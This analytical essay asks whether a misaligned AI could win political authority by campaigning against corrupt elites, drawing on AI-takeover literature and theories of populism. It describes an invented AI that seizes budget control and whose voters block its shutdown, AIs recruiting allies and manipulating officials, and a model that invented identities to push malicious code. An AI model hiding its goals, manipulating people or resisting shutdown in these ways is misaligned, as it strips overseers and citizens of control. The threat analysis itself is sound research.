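# Could a misaligned AI win political authority by campaigning against corrupt elites?

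## The argument in five premises

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. AI safety researchers worry that such a system might try to gain power over people, and they usually describe it doing so through hacking, weapons or secret influence on a few leaders. But it might also gain power through ordinary politics, using the methods of populist politicians. These politicians set a virtuous people against a corrupt elite, claim to speak for the people, and have won office by attracting supporters who distrust the political class.

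In one hypothetical case, a bribery scandal has just brought down a country's government. An AI system that millions of people there already use for advice begins to publish audits of public contracts. The audits are accurate, and two ministers resign over them. The system has no personal fortune and no relatives to give jobs to, and people start to say that it should govern. A new party promises to follow its recommendations, wins the next election and keeps the promise. Parliament gives the system control of procurement, then the budget, then the choice of auditors. Three years later, a researcher finds evidence that the system has been steering decisions toward its own goals. Its supporters believe the evidence is a smear by the old elite, and the government refuses to switch the system off.

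The argument behind this invented case has five premises:

1. Many citizens believe that those in power are corrupt.
2. An outsider can turn that belief into loyal support.
3. Citizens can accept an AI system as such an outsider.
4. The support gives the AI real authority.
5. Institutions do not prevent this or reverse it.

An outsider is a contender for power whom people see as having no part in the established political class, even if the contender is rich or well connected. Authority is the power to have one's decisions followed. It is formal when the law grants it, and effective when officials or citizens comply in practice. An AI could hold much effective authority without any formal authority. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) gave an early example of an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has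 never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. In politics, an AI could gain such authority through a human front, a person or party that carries out the AI's decisions, knowingly or not.

All five premises have to hold in the same country at roughly the same time. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 33 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be about 3 percent. Nobody has measured the real probabilities, and these figures only illustrate how steps that are each likely can be unlikely in combination. But Sotala warned against focusing on any single detailed story of AI takeover, because critics can fault its details even though quite different paths could lead to the same outcome. If premise 3 turned out to be false, that would weaken the case for the populist route but not for bribery, blackmail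 or quiet advice.

The early premises concern human politics, so they can be checked against past evidence. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, cited in a Jakarta Post essay (2026), about two-thirds of adults in France and the United States, and about half in Britain, believed their political system needed major changes. This supports premise 1 only in part, because people can want reform without believing that their leaders are corrupt. Premise 2 is familiar from existing work on politics. Transparency International has a brief on how populist and authoritarian politicians exploit anger at corruption, and *Drain the Swamp* (Gratton and Lee, 2025) presents a formal model of voters who want novices in place of experienced public servants.

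Premises 4 and 5 are easy to confuse. Popular support does not by itself confer authority, such as the power to sign decrees, and authority is only temporary if a court or the next parliament can take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause catastrophe, sets the same test for any path from concentrated power to permanent disempowerment. Its proponents have to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available correction mechanisms fail.

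### Why a power-seeking system would want supporters

The five premises assume that a misaligned AI exists. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper on how people could lose control of AI, describes two ways one could arise. Goal misspecification happens when developers train a system on an objective that fails to capture what they want. In goal misgeneralization, the objective is right, but the system learns a different goal that happened to fit it during training. The paper's example is a video-game agent that earned its reward only by collecting a coin, which was usually at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level, because it had learned to go there rather than to collect the coin.

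A mistake of this sort can indirectly lead a system to seek power, because staying switched on and having more control over its surroundings are useful for almost any goal. A capable system with an odd goal therefore has a reason to seek both, even if the goal has nothing to do with politics.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that until robots are as dexterous and common as people, a rogue AI would need humans to act for it in the physical world and human industry to supply its energy and hardware. Human supporters could help with each of these needs. The paper also lists what such a system might want from politics: more data centers, less regulation of AI, more concentrated power and faster progress in robotics. A friendly government could grant all of this lawfully.

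Supporters could also obstruct a shutdown. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes a scenario in which AIs with roughly human abilities recruit allies through deception, threats or genuine promises of better treatment later. The allies rent servers and acquire property in their own names, which makes the operation hard for the authorities to spot. Once the AIs have enough allies and destructive potential, governments hesitate to attack them. These allies give practical help, and there may not be many of them. An electorate would protect an AI differently, because anyone who wanted to switch it off would first have to overrule its voters.

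The case that legitimacy would help an AI comes mostly from human politics. Officials who think a ruler has a right to decide will obey without being threatened or bribed. An AI with a mandate, either its own or a party's, could expect cooperation from people who would resist the same orders from a hacker.

Campaigning has risks too. Some people are hard to persuade, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that trying to persuade them may reveal part of the plan. Public figures also attract investigators. But an AI that campaigned openly would have to hide only its goals, while one that worked in secret would also have to hide its wish for influence.

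AI systems of late 2026 already have some of the skills involved. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that they can out-argue skilled people in writing. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, during a security test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. Nobody had prompted the model to do this, and vigilant people stopped the attempt.

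### How close the AI safety literature comes

Writers on AI safety have long considered that people might willingly give an AI power. In 2018 Sotala listed reasons why developers might release an AI on purpose, including competitive pressure, desperation and confidence in its values. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) included "political strategy" in a list of dangerous capabilities, alongside persuasion and the acquisition of weapons. The entry covers the social modelling and planning needed to gain and use political influence, which would be as useful to a lobbyist as to a populist politician.

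*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* comes closer to describing an AI that gains power through elections. In its rough sketch of a takeover, the AI gathers resources and skills, then gains influence in society through bribery, hacking and manipulation of public opinion, and finally disempowers humanity. Persuasion through social media could shift public opinion and therefore elections. The paper spends more time on leaders, though. Where power is concentrated, an AI need only persuade the person at the top, and a dictator might further its goals in exchange for technological or political advantages. The AI influences elections from outside, so voters do not have to know that it exists, let alone like it.

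Other work considers AIs that manipulate insiders. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a taxonomy of risky behavior in AI models, includes "leadership manipulation", in which a model identifies key decision-makers and tailors its messages to get them to relax safety measures or widen its permissions. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical busy politician whose AI tries to turn them against a longtime adviser. Over a month, a remark by the chief of staff, a think-tank report and a wave of real and synthetic emails from constituents all suggest that the adviser is disloyal. The politician gives in because the AI has been right so often before. The charge that a trusted insider is secretly a traitor somewhat resembles populist rhetoric, but here the audience is one officeholder.

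A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* doubted that AIs would be. The commenter expected them to resemble human technical advisers, who are often biased toward their own field and have real influence but aren't extremely persuasive. This is a fair objection to the adviser scenario, but it is weaker against the populist route, where supporters follow a leader out of loyalty and may never weigh the advice.

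AI 2027, a month-by-month forecast written as a story, is probably the fullest account of an AI gaining political authority. Its AI, Agent-5, does nearly the opposite of what a political outsider would do. It wins over an American AI company and then the government through ordinary lobbying, traded favors and very good advice. AI 2027 avoids assuming any magical power to persuade, and suggests the plot would hold up even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 could attempt an open coup, but people might still manage to shut it down, so it works inside the existing establishment. By the middle of 2028 it still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, which gives it effective authority with very little formal authority.

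Public opinion in AI 2027 doesn't support the populist argument. When the AI company releases a powerful model, 25 percent of Americans approve of the company and 60 percent disapprove, and people see AI as a Big Tech plot to take their jobs. Opinion improves later, with prosperity, after the AI has entrenched itself. A fictional scenario can't establish what voters would do, but AI 2027 reflects careful thought about how an AI might come to power, and it treats winning the trust of officials first as the natural route.

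Levy and colleagues write that researchers have acknowledged AI persuasion as a threat to human control but have not studied it systematically, and they leave persuasion of the mass public to social scientists. Some political scientists have started from populism instead. *Chatbot politicians*, part of The Loop's series on the future of populism, observes that chatbots can take populist positions while their technology makes them seem expert and neutral, which is close to premise 3. The essay in The Jakarta Post finds the idea of replacing politicians with disinterested, incorruptible AI both tempting and frightening. Neither piece is about the danger of an AI with goals of its own.

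The anti-corruption version of the argument therefore seems to rest mostly on analogy. One body of writing describes AIs that seek power, another describes people who won power by denouncing corruption, and only premise 3 connects them. If voters do not respond to an AI as they respond to a human outsider, even strong evidence about human populists has little bearing on AI.

### Whose ends the AI serves

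An AI can also play a large part in someone's rise to power without having ambitions of its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that this can happen when the technology behaves exactly as its operators intend. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how small groups might seize power, points out that a head of state with exclusive access to advanced AI would have unusual help with strategy, propaganda and finding legal weak points in constitutional safeguards. If a politician uses AI as a tool to campaign against corruption and then dismantle the courts, the goals are the politician's, and this is populism aided by AI.

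A small group might instead use AI to take power for itself, with or without a public following. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions, and that a group able to hack a state's autonomous weapons might need only a fraction of the state's forces. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the chief executive secretly makes the company's AI loyal to him, the AI improves his public image until a personality cult forms, and an ally wins the presidency. The president keeps the formal authority while the executive makes the real decisions. Members of the project estimate a 2 to 20 percent chance that some chief executive becomes dictator by such means, assuming no AI takes over first.

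The five premises fit only an AI that acts for its own ends, not one that serves a person seeking power, and the two dangers call for different responses. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) explains that better alignment would not remove the danger from people, because a fully aligned system pursues human goals, including those of thoughtless or malicious humans. To guard against a would-be dictator, the AI Futures Project recommends openness about what happens inside AI companies and close oversight of everyone who works there, which it expects to be considerably easier than preventing misalignment.

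The cases could be very hard to tell apart as they happen. The AI Futures Project concedes that a chief executive seizing power with a loyal AI would look basically identical from the outside to an AI exploiting the chief executive and turning on him later. Voters would also struggle to distinguish an honest system, a politician's tool and a misaligned AI, because all three could publish the same accurate audits of the same crooked contracts. A politician acting as the public face of the misaligned AI might sincerely believe it was a tool.

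## The people against the corrupt elite

Many people who think their politicians are corrupt aren't populists, and may vote for another party or stop voting. Populism is one way for an outsider to turn the belief in premise 1 into the loyal support in premise 2. Political scientists disagree about what populism is, and some of their definitions apply much more easily than others to a populist that isn't a person.

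### Four accounts of populism

The political scientist Cas Mudde restated a widely used definition of populism in his 2019 lecture *Populism in Europe*. He defines it as a thin-centred ideology that divides society into two homogeneous, hostile groups, the pure people and the corrupt elite, and demands that politics express the people's general will. It is "thin" because it covers little else, so populists take the rest of their program from socialism, nationalism or some other fuller ideology, and they can be on the left or the right. The definition doesn't require a leader, human or otherwise. A chatbot can write a populist speech, and the ideas in it are the same whoever delivers it, but the definition doesn't cover whether people would believe those ideas coming from a machine.

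Other theorists ask how a populist following forms. The Argentine political theorist Ernesto Laclau, in *On Populist Reason* (2005), imagined rural migrants who settle in the shantytowns of a growing industrial city and ask the local authorities for housing. If they get it, the matter ends. If they don't, they begin to notice that their neighbors' requests for water, schools or clinics have also gone unmet. These demands have nothing in common except that nobody has met them. Laclau called the bond between the demands a chain of equivalence, and it separates the people who made them from the authorities who ignored them.

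This solidarity stays vague until one demand, word or image comes to represent all the demands. Laclau called such a symbol an empty signifier, because it loses its particular meaning as it comes to represent more demands. The symbols of the Polish trade union Solidarity first stood for the claims of workers in Gdańsk and later for opposition to the whole regime. The symbol is often a leader's name, and Laclau thought that a movement depends more on such a name when its demands are more varied.

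Kusumoto (2025), in *On the Ambiguities of Laclauian Populist Leadership*, points out that something other than an actual leader could play this unifying role. Juan Perón's is the clearest example of a name doing so. After a coup drove Perón out of Argentina in 1955, he kept his influence through letters and other unofficial messages, which recipients could interpret fairly freely, so rival factions could each believe he agreed with them. When he returned in 1973 and became president again, he had to make decisions that left less room for interpretation, and the coalition fell apart.

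An AI system would be well suited to the role Perón played in exile. Millions of people could consult it privately about their own complaints, and each might conclude that it was on their side. But once it controlled the budget, it would have to refuse some of them. On Laclau's account, then, an AI has good prospects as a campaigner but worse ones in government.

Müller (2016), in *What Is Populism?*, argues that criticizing elites is necessary for populism but not sufficient, since practically every American presidential candidate runs against Washington. Populists also claim that they alone represent the people. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, once told his domestic critics, "We are the people. Who are you?" The claim to sole representation is moral, so losing an election doesn't refute it. After his defeat in 2006, the left-wing politician Andrés Manuel López Obrador declared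 himself Mexico's legitimate president. The right-wing Viktor Orbán insisted that the nation could not be in opposition when he lost Hungary's 2002 election.

In Müller's account, populist leaders need not be charismatic or even outsiders. Orbán and the Dutch politician Geert Wilders have spent their adult lives in parliament. Populists also accept an elite as long as it is a "proper" one that carries out the people's wishes. The Austrian far-right politician Heinz-Christian Strache campaigned on the slogan "HE wants what WE want", which is about his aims, not his background. An AI could make the same claim without passing for an ordinary citizen, though it would still have to give followers a sense of direct connection, which Müller thinks populist leaders need.

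Kurt Weyland argues in *The Populist Threat to Democracy* (2024) that what populists do matters more than what they say. He defines populism as a strategy in which a personal, usually charismatic leader wins and uses power through direct ties to a large, varied and mostly unorganized following. Max Weber called authority charismatic when people obey a leader because they believe the leader has extraordinary qualities. Weyland objects that definitions like Mudde's treat "the people" as an actor, even though such a mixed group can't act or even agree on what it wants. In practice its members hand their power to a leader, who then speaks as the people. This happened even in Podemos, a Spanish left-wing party that had promised participation from below.

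Weyland's definition would be the hardest for an AI to satisfy. He counts Venezuela's Hugo Chávez as a populist but not Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's chosen successor, because Maduro lacks charisma. If Chávez's endorsement couldn't make Maduro a populist leader, an AI can't count on becoming one by giving good advice. An AI could more easily form the direct ties with supporters that the definition also requires. Chávez spent hours on live television to keep a presence in his supporters' lives, while a popular AI assistant talks to its users every day. An AI that worked through a human front could also rely on that person's charisma.

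The differences are smaller in practice than these debates suggest. *Populism in Europe* observes that scholars who follow Mudde and those who follow Laclau often do similar empirical work. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser also see merit in treating populism as a deliberately unpolished style of politics. The most useful test of what an AI says combines the moral division in Mudde's definition with the claim to sole representation in Müller's. Laclau and Weyland are more helpful on what happens next, when a following forms and somebody gains control of it.

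### From many complaints to one culprit

Suppose that in the invented country where a bribery scandal brought down the government, rents are rising, a hospital has closed and the trains run late. These problems may have separate causes, such as too few new homes, a shortage of nurses and worn-out track. A populist begins by blaming all three on the same people. Laclau stresses that this link comes from outside the complaints, because nothing about a late train points to an oligarchy. Blaming "the oligarchy" gives the tenants, patients and passengers a common identity and turns their various local opponents into a single enemy. The complaints don't determine whom people blame. In Kusumoto's example of a city with unemployment, high utility bills and crime, residents could blame either neglectful officials or immigrants.

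The populist then makes the charge moral. A better-informed minister can correct a mistaken estimate of the cost of repairing the track, but if the whole political class is corrupt, better information won't help. The remedy is then to remove the class, and compromising with it starts to look like complicity. A real scandal makes this step easier, because the populist can present two ministers who took bribes as typical of hundreds of politicians who didn't. Müller notes that populists often contrast honest, hardworking people with an elite that lives off them. Right-wing populists frequently accuse a group at the bottom of society of doing the same.

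Finally, populists treat criticism of them as evidence against the critics. If the leader truly represents the people, a lost election or a hostile court ruling must be explained some other way, such as by secret interference from the elite. Müller therefore regards conspiracy theories as a product of populism's own logic. These theories remain useful once a populist is in office. Chávez blamed his failures on sabotage by the old oligarchy and, when that was implausible, on the United States. Exposing a populist's own corruption seldom does much damage either, because followers believe the leader is acting on their behalf.

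Followers can reach this position by reasoning correctly from their assumptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supporter is 80 percent sure a leader is honest. She thinks the press would have a 90 percent chance of attacking an honest leader, because honesty threatens the elite, but only a 60 percent chance of attacking a dishonest one, because the elite could make deals with him. When a damaging story appears, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, raises her confidence in the leader to about 86 percent. Any supporter who thinks the press is more likely to attack honest leaders will trust a leader more after each attack.

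A misaligned AI would benefit greatly from this last step. The evidence against it would probably come from researchers, auditors and AI companies, whom its supporters could easily count as part of the elite. Few voters could check the technical evidence themselves.

The frame has limits, though. Weyland argues that populists can dramatize a crisis but can't create one where people face no serious problems. Following Weber, he also argues that charismatic leaders have to deliver results, and that their followers may turn on them if they clearly fail. An AI could dismiss a research paper about its goals as a smear more easily than it could explain away empty shops.

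### Distrust, technocracy and stealth democracy

Ordinary distrust of elites doesn't include the populist's claim to be the only one who represents the people. Müller accepts that attacks on elites are often justified, whether they come from Bernie Sanders in the United States or the left-wing Syriza party in Greece. Democratic politicians differ from populists, in his view, because they treat their claim to represent people as something an election can disprove. A voter who thinks the government is corrupt, but accepts that its supporters are citizens with a legitimate point of view, is not a populist. Someone who distrusts everybody in public life isn't one either, and may be just as suspicious of whoever built the AI.

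Technocracy is rule justified by expertise and results instead of by election or the popular will. Caramani (2017), in *Will vs. Reason*, finds that populism and technocracy both challenge party government, in which parties represent different interests and compete to govern. Populists and technocrats both assume that society has one common interest that someone can identify without parties as intermediaries. Populists look for it in the will of the people, while technocrats rely on the reasoning of experts.

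The political theorists Christopher Bickerton and Carlo Invernizzi Accetti argue that populism and technocracy complement each other. They use the word technopopulism for politics that appeals to both the whole people and expertise. Party democracy treats competing interests and values as equally legitimate in principle. As City Journal's *We're Not So Different, You and I* explains, that conflicts both with the idea that the people have a single will and with the idea that experts know the political truth. Italy's Five Star Movement is a standard example of technopopulism, but the combination is much older. Canada's Social Credit movement wanted the people to set the broad aims of policy and experts to work out how to achieve them.

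A different kind of discontent is stealth democracy, which the American political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse described in 2002. Stealth democrats are dissatisfied with elected politicians but don't want to take part in more decisions themselves. They want capable, independent people to act quickly, without visible political argument. Pilet, Vittori and colleagues (2024), in *The Preferred Governing Actors of Populist Supporters*, note that such citizens look to experts and business leaders. Like populists, stealth democrats dislike drawn-out deliberation and favour outsiders, but they don't share the populist view that the people should decide.

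An AI that quietly ran the ministries would suit stealth democrats, but populists might see it as one more authority set up without consulting the people.

### How surveys measure populist attitudes

Researchers usually measure populist attitudes by asking people how strongly they agree with certain statements. Agnes Akkerman, Cas Mudde and Andrej Zaslove published an influential set in 2014. It includes statements that politicians should follow the will of the people, that the people should make the most important policy decisions themselves, that the respondent would rather be represented by an ordinary citizen than a professional politician, and that politics is ultimately a struggle between good and evil. Some statements don't distinguish well between attitudes. For example, a populist, a stealth democrat and a tired supporter of the government could all agree that elected officials talk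 too much and do too little.

How researchers combine the answers also matters. Suppose they score three components from 1 to 5: hostility to the elite, belief in popular rule, and a view of politics as good against evil. One respondent scores 5, 2 and 2, and another scores 3 on all three. Both average 3, but the first mostly just dislikes politicians and might prefer to be governed by experts. If populism requires every component, a person's lowest score is a better guide than the average. Here the lowest scores are 2 and 3, which separates the two respondents, but with this method one misread question can decide the result. A survey that measured only hostility to the elite couldn't distinguish populists from people who just dislike politicians, and could make the audience for a populist AI look much larger than it is.

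Votes are an imperfect substitute for these scales, because many people who vote for populist parties don't hold populist attitudes. Weyland complains that the most rigorous method of scoring politicians' speeches misses Argentina's Carlos Menem and Colombia's Álvaro Uribe, whom specialists on the region almost all consider populists. But he is defending a rival definition of populism, and these omissions are errors only if the specialists are right.

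Pilet and colleagues asked more directly whom people want in charge, in a January 2022 online survey of about 1,500 people in each of eight European countries. Supporters of populist parties on both the left and the right wanted citizens to have a greater role. They were also more favorable than others to business leaders, military generals and religious leaders. The researchers had expected this only on the right. Left-wing populists wanted scientific experts to have more influence, but right-wing populists were less enthusiastic, possibly because of the experience of Covid-19.

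Wanting more power for both citizens and generals doesn't fit easily with any one theory of government. Many of these voters may care most about taking decisions away from politicians, which would help almost any outsider. But the division over scientists suggests that an AI presenting itself as an expert would appeal to one wing of populism more than the other. Caramani's *People Haven’t Had Enough of Experts*, a study of nine European democracies, also found distinct groups of citizens with technocratic, populist and party-democratic outlooks. A message from an AI that won over one group might not work on another.

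### Two appeals an AI could make

An AI that told voters "I have only data and no interests" would be making a technocratic appeal. It asks for trust on the grounds of its claimed knowledge and impartiality, and gives the people no role. This appeal addresses the complaint that politicians enrich themselves, and stealth democrats might welcome it, but it offers little to voters who complain that nobody in power listens.

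The appeal also relies on a narrow view of interests as personal enrichment. A misaligned AI has goals, even if it has no use for personal wealth. An anti-corruption investigator looking for hidden assets could find nothing, and voters might take that as proof of good intentions.

A second AI promises, "I carry out what you all vote for." This addresses the grievance that governments ignore the public. Taken literally, the promise could describe a tool of direct democracy that puts referendum results into effect and reverses course when voters change their minds. It becomes populist if the AI takes "you all" to mean that voters have a single will and that the losing side is not fully part of the people. Nigel Farage treated the losing side this way when he called the Brexit vote a victory for "real people", although 48 percent had voted to remain.

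Sometimes voters have no single will for the AI to carry out. Suppose three equally large groups rank hospitals, roads and tax cuts. The first group ranks them in that order, the second ranks them roads, tax cuts, hospitals, and the third ranks them tax cuts, hospitals, roads. Two-thirds of voters then prefer hospitals to roads, two-thirds prefer roads to tax cuts, and two-thirds prefer tax cuts to hospitals. If the AI holds a vote on two options and then pits the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the AI could obey every vote and still choose the outcome by setting the order.

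A misaligned AI that claimed to speak for the people would also have an excuse when its policies failed. Müller describes how populists present their program as detailed instructions from the people, which lets them say they only did as they were told. Representatives who openly use their own judgment, by contrast, have to defend it at the next election.

There is some evidence that populist discontent is partly a wish to be heard. Theuwis and Kindt, in *Populist attitudes as thermometers of democratic quality*, measured participants' populist attitudes immediately before and after four local meetings at which residents decided how to spend part of a public budget. Scores fell significantly among participants who had started out as populists and did not change significantly among the others. In interviews, populists whose scores had dropped said they had felt involved and that the politicians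 present had treated them with respect. Four meetings are a small sample, and the researchers could not tell from the scores alone what had caused the change or whether it would last.

If the interviews are a good guide, people wanted both influence over the money and recognition from those in power. An AI that counted votes faithfully might give them the influence but not the recognition. If a government offered both, the AI would have less to campaign on.

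An AI could also combine the two appeals, much as Social Credit did, by asking people what they want and promising to find the best way to get it. This technopopulist version addresses both grievances, and it would suit a misaligned AI better than either appeal alone. The arrangement would feel democratic because voters would choose the goals, but the AI's control over the methods would let it pursue its own goals where voters would find that hardest to notice.

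## When corruption scandals bring outsiders to power

According to premise 2, an outsider can turn the belief that leaders are corrupt into loyal support. In Italy, Brazil and Guatemala, investigators exposed corruption at the top, established parties lost voters, and a candidate who promised to clean up government won the next national election. Winning one election is easier than keeping supporters, though, and the three winners kept theirs for very different lengths of time.

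### From investigation to election

In February 1992, police in Milan arrested Mario Chiesa, a Socialist who ran a public nursing home, as he took a bribe from a cleaning contractor. The Clean Hands inquiry grew from this arrest and found that companies all over Italy were illegally paying political parties for public contracts. *Never Forget the First Time* (Aassve, Daniele and Le Moglie, 2018) reports that about 23 percent of members of parliament faced charges of corruption or related crimes, and that the scheme involved about three-quarters of the members from the two main ruling parties. At its peak in 1993, the scandal appeared on almost 90 percent of the front pages of *Corriere della Sera*, the country's most-read newspaper. The Christian Democrats, who had governed since 1948, and the Socialists had together won about 43 percent of the vote in 1992, but both parties soon dissolved.

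The scandal did less damage to the main left-wing opposition party, made up mostly of former communists, and the party expected to win the 1994 election. Many former Christian Democrat voters wanted anyone else to win. Silvio Berlusconi, who owned Italy's three largest private television networks, entered politics in January and won the election in March. He ran as a businessman from outside politics, although he was a friend of the Socialist leader Bettino Craxi, who as prime minister in the 1980s had kept Berlusconi's networks on the air by decree.

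Brazil's Car Wash inquiry began in March 2014 with money launderers who used a petrol station in Brasília. It led investigators to the state oil company, Petrobras, where contractors had overcharged for years and shared the proceeds with executives and politicians. The scandal implicated the governing Workers' Party and its main rivals. Congress removed President Dilma Rousseff in 2016, formally for breaking budget rules. In 2018 her predecessor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, went to prison on a corruption conviction that the Supreme Court later annulled. Jair Bolsonaro won that year's presidential runoff with 55 percent of the vote. Although he had sat in Congress for 27 years, mostly on its margins, he campaigned as an enemy of the system.

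The sequence fits Brazil less well than Italy. The main center-right party's candidate won under 5 percent of the vote, but the Workers' Party took 45 percent in the runoff and remained the largest party in the lower house. Lula led the polls from his prison cell until the electoral court barred him from running. Brazil had also suffered a deep recession and a wave of murders, and Bolsonaro promised to be tough on crime. Aassve and colleagues mention an analysis by the economist Claudio Ferraz that found no effect of corruption on the vote for Bolsonaro, though they warn that such effects are hard to measure.

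In April 2015 Guatemalan prosecutors and a UN-backed anti-corruption commission exposed a ring of officials who took bribes from importers to lower their customs duties. After weeks of protests the vice president resigned in May, and President Otto Pérez Molina followed in September, days before the election. The favorite to succeed him, Manuel Baldizón, was also in trouble because investigators had accused his running mate of links to money laundering. Jimmy Morales, a television comedian who had never held office, campaigned as "neither corrupt nor a thief". He led the first round with 24 percent and won the runoff with 67 percent.

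No Guatemalan party has won the presidency twice since civilian rule returned in the 1980s, so the governing party would probably have lost even without the scandal, but the scandal changed who replaced it.

Eight years later Guatemalans chose a different kind of outsider. Bernardo Arévalo, a sociologist and former diplomat, led a small party that had grown out of the 2015 protests. The authorities had disqualified several better-known challengers, but Arévalo was so far behind in the polls that they didn't bother to disqualify him. In the first round, in June 2023, spoiled ballots outnumbered the votes for any candidate, and he reached the runoff with about 12 percent of all votes cast. He won it with about 60 percent. Prosecutors then tried to suspend his party and overturn the result. Arévalo fought them in court while his supporters protested, and he took office in January 2024.

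Arévalo attacked corrupt elites as bluntly as Morales had, but he kept to his constitutional powers and did not claim to be the only legitimate voice of the people. By Müller's test, he is a critic of the elite but not a populist. Both men won their runoffs against Sandra Torres, a former first lady whom many voters associated with the old politics. Which kind of outsider won depended heavily on who was still on the ballot when voters turned against her. An AI or its human front would have to compete with honest reformers for such voters.

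### Outsiders as a punishment

*Political Accountability with Outsiders* (Auriol, Bonneton and Polborn, 2025) offers one reason why voters who are angry with a government sometimes elect an outsider instead of the main opposition party. Voters in its model have no special liking for outsiders, but occasionally elect one to keep other politicians honest.

The model has a single representative voter, who stands in for the moderates who decide elections, and a large supply of insiders and outsiders. Each term, whoever is in office chooses between a policy that people associate with the elite and one that they associate with the masses. A bailout of a foreign country, for example, is an elite policy. Everyone benefits if it prevents a financial crisis at home, and nobody needs it if there is no risk of a crisis. But sometimes it would rescue a few banks and do nothing for anyone else, so insiders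 want it and voters don't. Insiders know which situation the country is in. Outsiders don't, and always choose the policy for the masses.

The voter sees which policy the incumbent chose, but has only unreliable evidence of whether it was the right one. A wrong policy always looks like a failure, but bad luck or misleading news may make a right policy look like one too.

Insiders value being in office, but they also care about policy. An insider who loses to another insider can expect similar policies to continue, whereas an outsider will reverse them. Electing an outsider is therefore a harsher punishment, but it also gives the voter a less competent government, so the voter does it only when a policy seems to have failed and also looks good for the elite. If a policy seems to work, the voter keeps the incumbent. If a policy that favors the masses seems to fail, the voter either forgives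 the incumbent or picks another insider, because an insider had no selfish reason to choose that policy.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the threat. Suppose the elite policy is right for everyone in 40 percent of terms, the policy for the masses is right for everyone in another 40 percent, and interests conflict in the remaining 20 percent. A right policy looks successful half the time. An insider values a term in office at 10 and getting their preferred policy at 6, and gives each future term 70 percent of the weight of the one before.

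When interests conflict, an insider who does what the voter wants gives up a benefit worth 6 and gains an even chance of re-election. That chance is worth about 5.4, counting all later terms, so the insider does better by cheating if the worst punishment is defeat by another insider. The threat of losing to an outsider raises the value of behaving well by about 1.5, to about 6.9, because the insider also avoids a term in which the government rejects the elite policy even when the country needs it. Behaving well is then worth more than the 6 given up, so the insider serves the voter.

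With this threat in place, insiders always choose the right policy. They win re-election in 50 percent of terms. In 30 percent, the policy for the masses seems to fail and another insider takes over. In the other 20 percent, the elite policy seems to fail and an outsider wins. Every outsider victory therefore punishes an insider who did nothing wrong. The voter has to carry out the threat anyway, because otherwise future insiders won't believe it.

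With these numbers, an outsider also does the job worse than a self-serving insider, making the wrong choice in 40 percent of terms rather than 20 percent. If there were no later elections, the voter would therefore keep the insider. Auriol and colleagues call the outsider vote an investment in the conduct of later governments. Voters with better information would not need to make that investment. If right policies looked successful 90 percent of the time, the prospect of losing to another insider would be enough to keep incumbents honest.

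In the model, voters turn to an outsider when they suspect insiders of favoring the elite. The model is about policies, not bribes, but a corruption scandal raises the same suspicion. A recession alone would lead voters to choose another insider. Auriol and colleagues illustrate the difference with French fuel prices. A planned tax rise of a few cents a liter set off the yellow vest protests in 2018, because people who had to drive long distances to work thought it unfair. Prices rose by more after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, without similar unrest. This example fits the theory, but it concerns protests, and nobody has tested the model directly on elections that followed scandals.

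In the model, an insider who promises to govern like an outsider for a term can serve as the punishment just as well as a real outsider, and may have a longer career afterward. This makes it less surprising that Jair Bolsonaro, a congressman for 27 years, and Silvio Berlusconi, a friend of Bettino Craxi, both won as outsiders.

In the model, however, such a voter puts an outsider in office for one term and then goes back to an insider. Auriol and colleagues attribute the swings in support for Austria's Freedom Party, which won 26 percent in 2017, 16 percent in 2019 and 29 percent in 2024, to this kind of strategic voting. The 2019 drop has a simpler explanation, since it followed the release of a video in which the party's leader, Strache, discussed trading public contracts for political help. The model also allows for sincere supporters. But strategic voters who put an AI in power would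 expect to remove it at the next election, and the model assumes that they could.

### Distrust without corruption

Voters can also turn against the state even when no official has taken a bribe. Gratton and Lee model a conflict between voters and experienced public servants who want mostly the same things. The officials worry more than voters do about missing an emergency, perhaps because their jobs are safe even if the response damages the economy.

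How often this leads to disagreement depends on the officials' competence. Suppose there is an emergency 30 percent of the time, and the officials' assessment is right 75 percent of the time. When they detect no threat, the chance of an emergency is still 12.5 percent. Voters who think a false alarm is as bad as a missed emergency would want to do nothing, while officials who think a false alarm is only a tenth as bad would want to act. If the officials' assessments were right 95 percent of the time, the remaining risk would be about 2 percent, and they would agree with the voters to do nothing.

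Voters who discover that officials acted without evidence may elect a leader who promises to replace those officials with novices. Gratton and Lee call this informed populism. They distinguish it from preemptive populism, in which voters don't wait for proof and so sometimes remove officials who were right. Preemptive populism could help explain why populism returned in Italy long after Clean Hands. Gratton and Lee link the later wave to a decline in the quality of the civil service that began in the late 1990s. They also find in European survey data that people who distrust public servants are more likely to support anti-elite populist parties, but this is only a correlation.

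Another outcome of their model is closer to the danger from AI. If officials are very good at providing services, voters keep them in office even after learning that they ignored their mandate, because novices would be much worse. An AI that had run procurement well for several years might be in the same position. It could then stay in power after its real goals were exposed, even if it had no loyal followers.

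### What news of corruption does to voters

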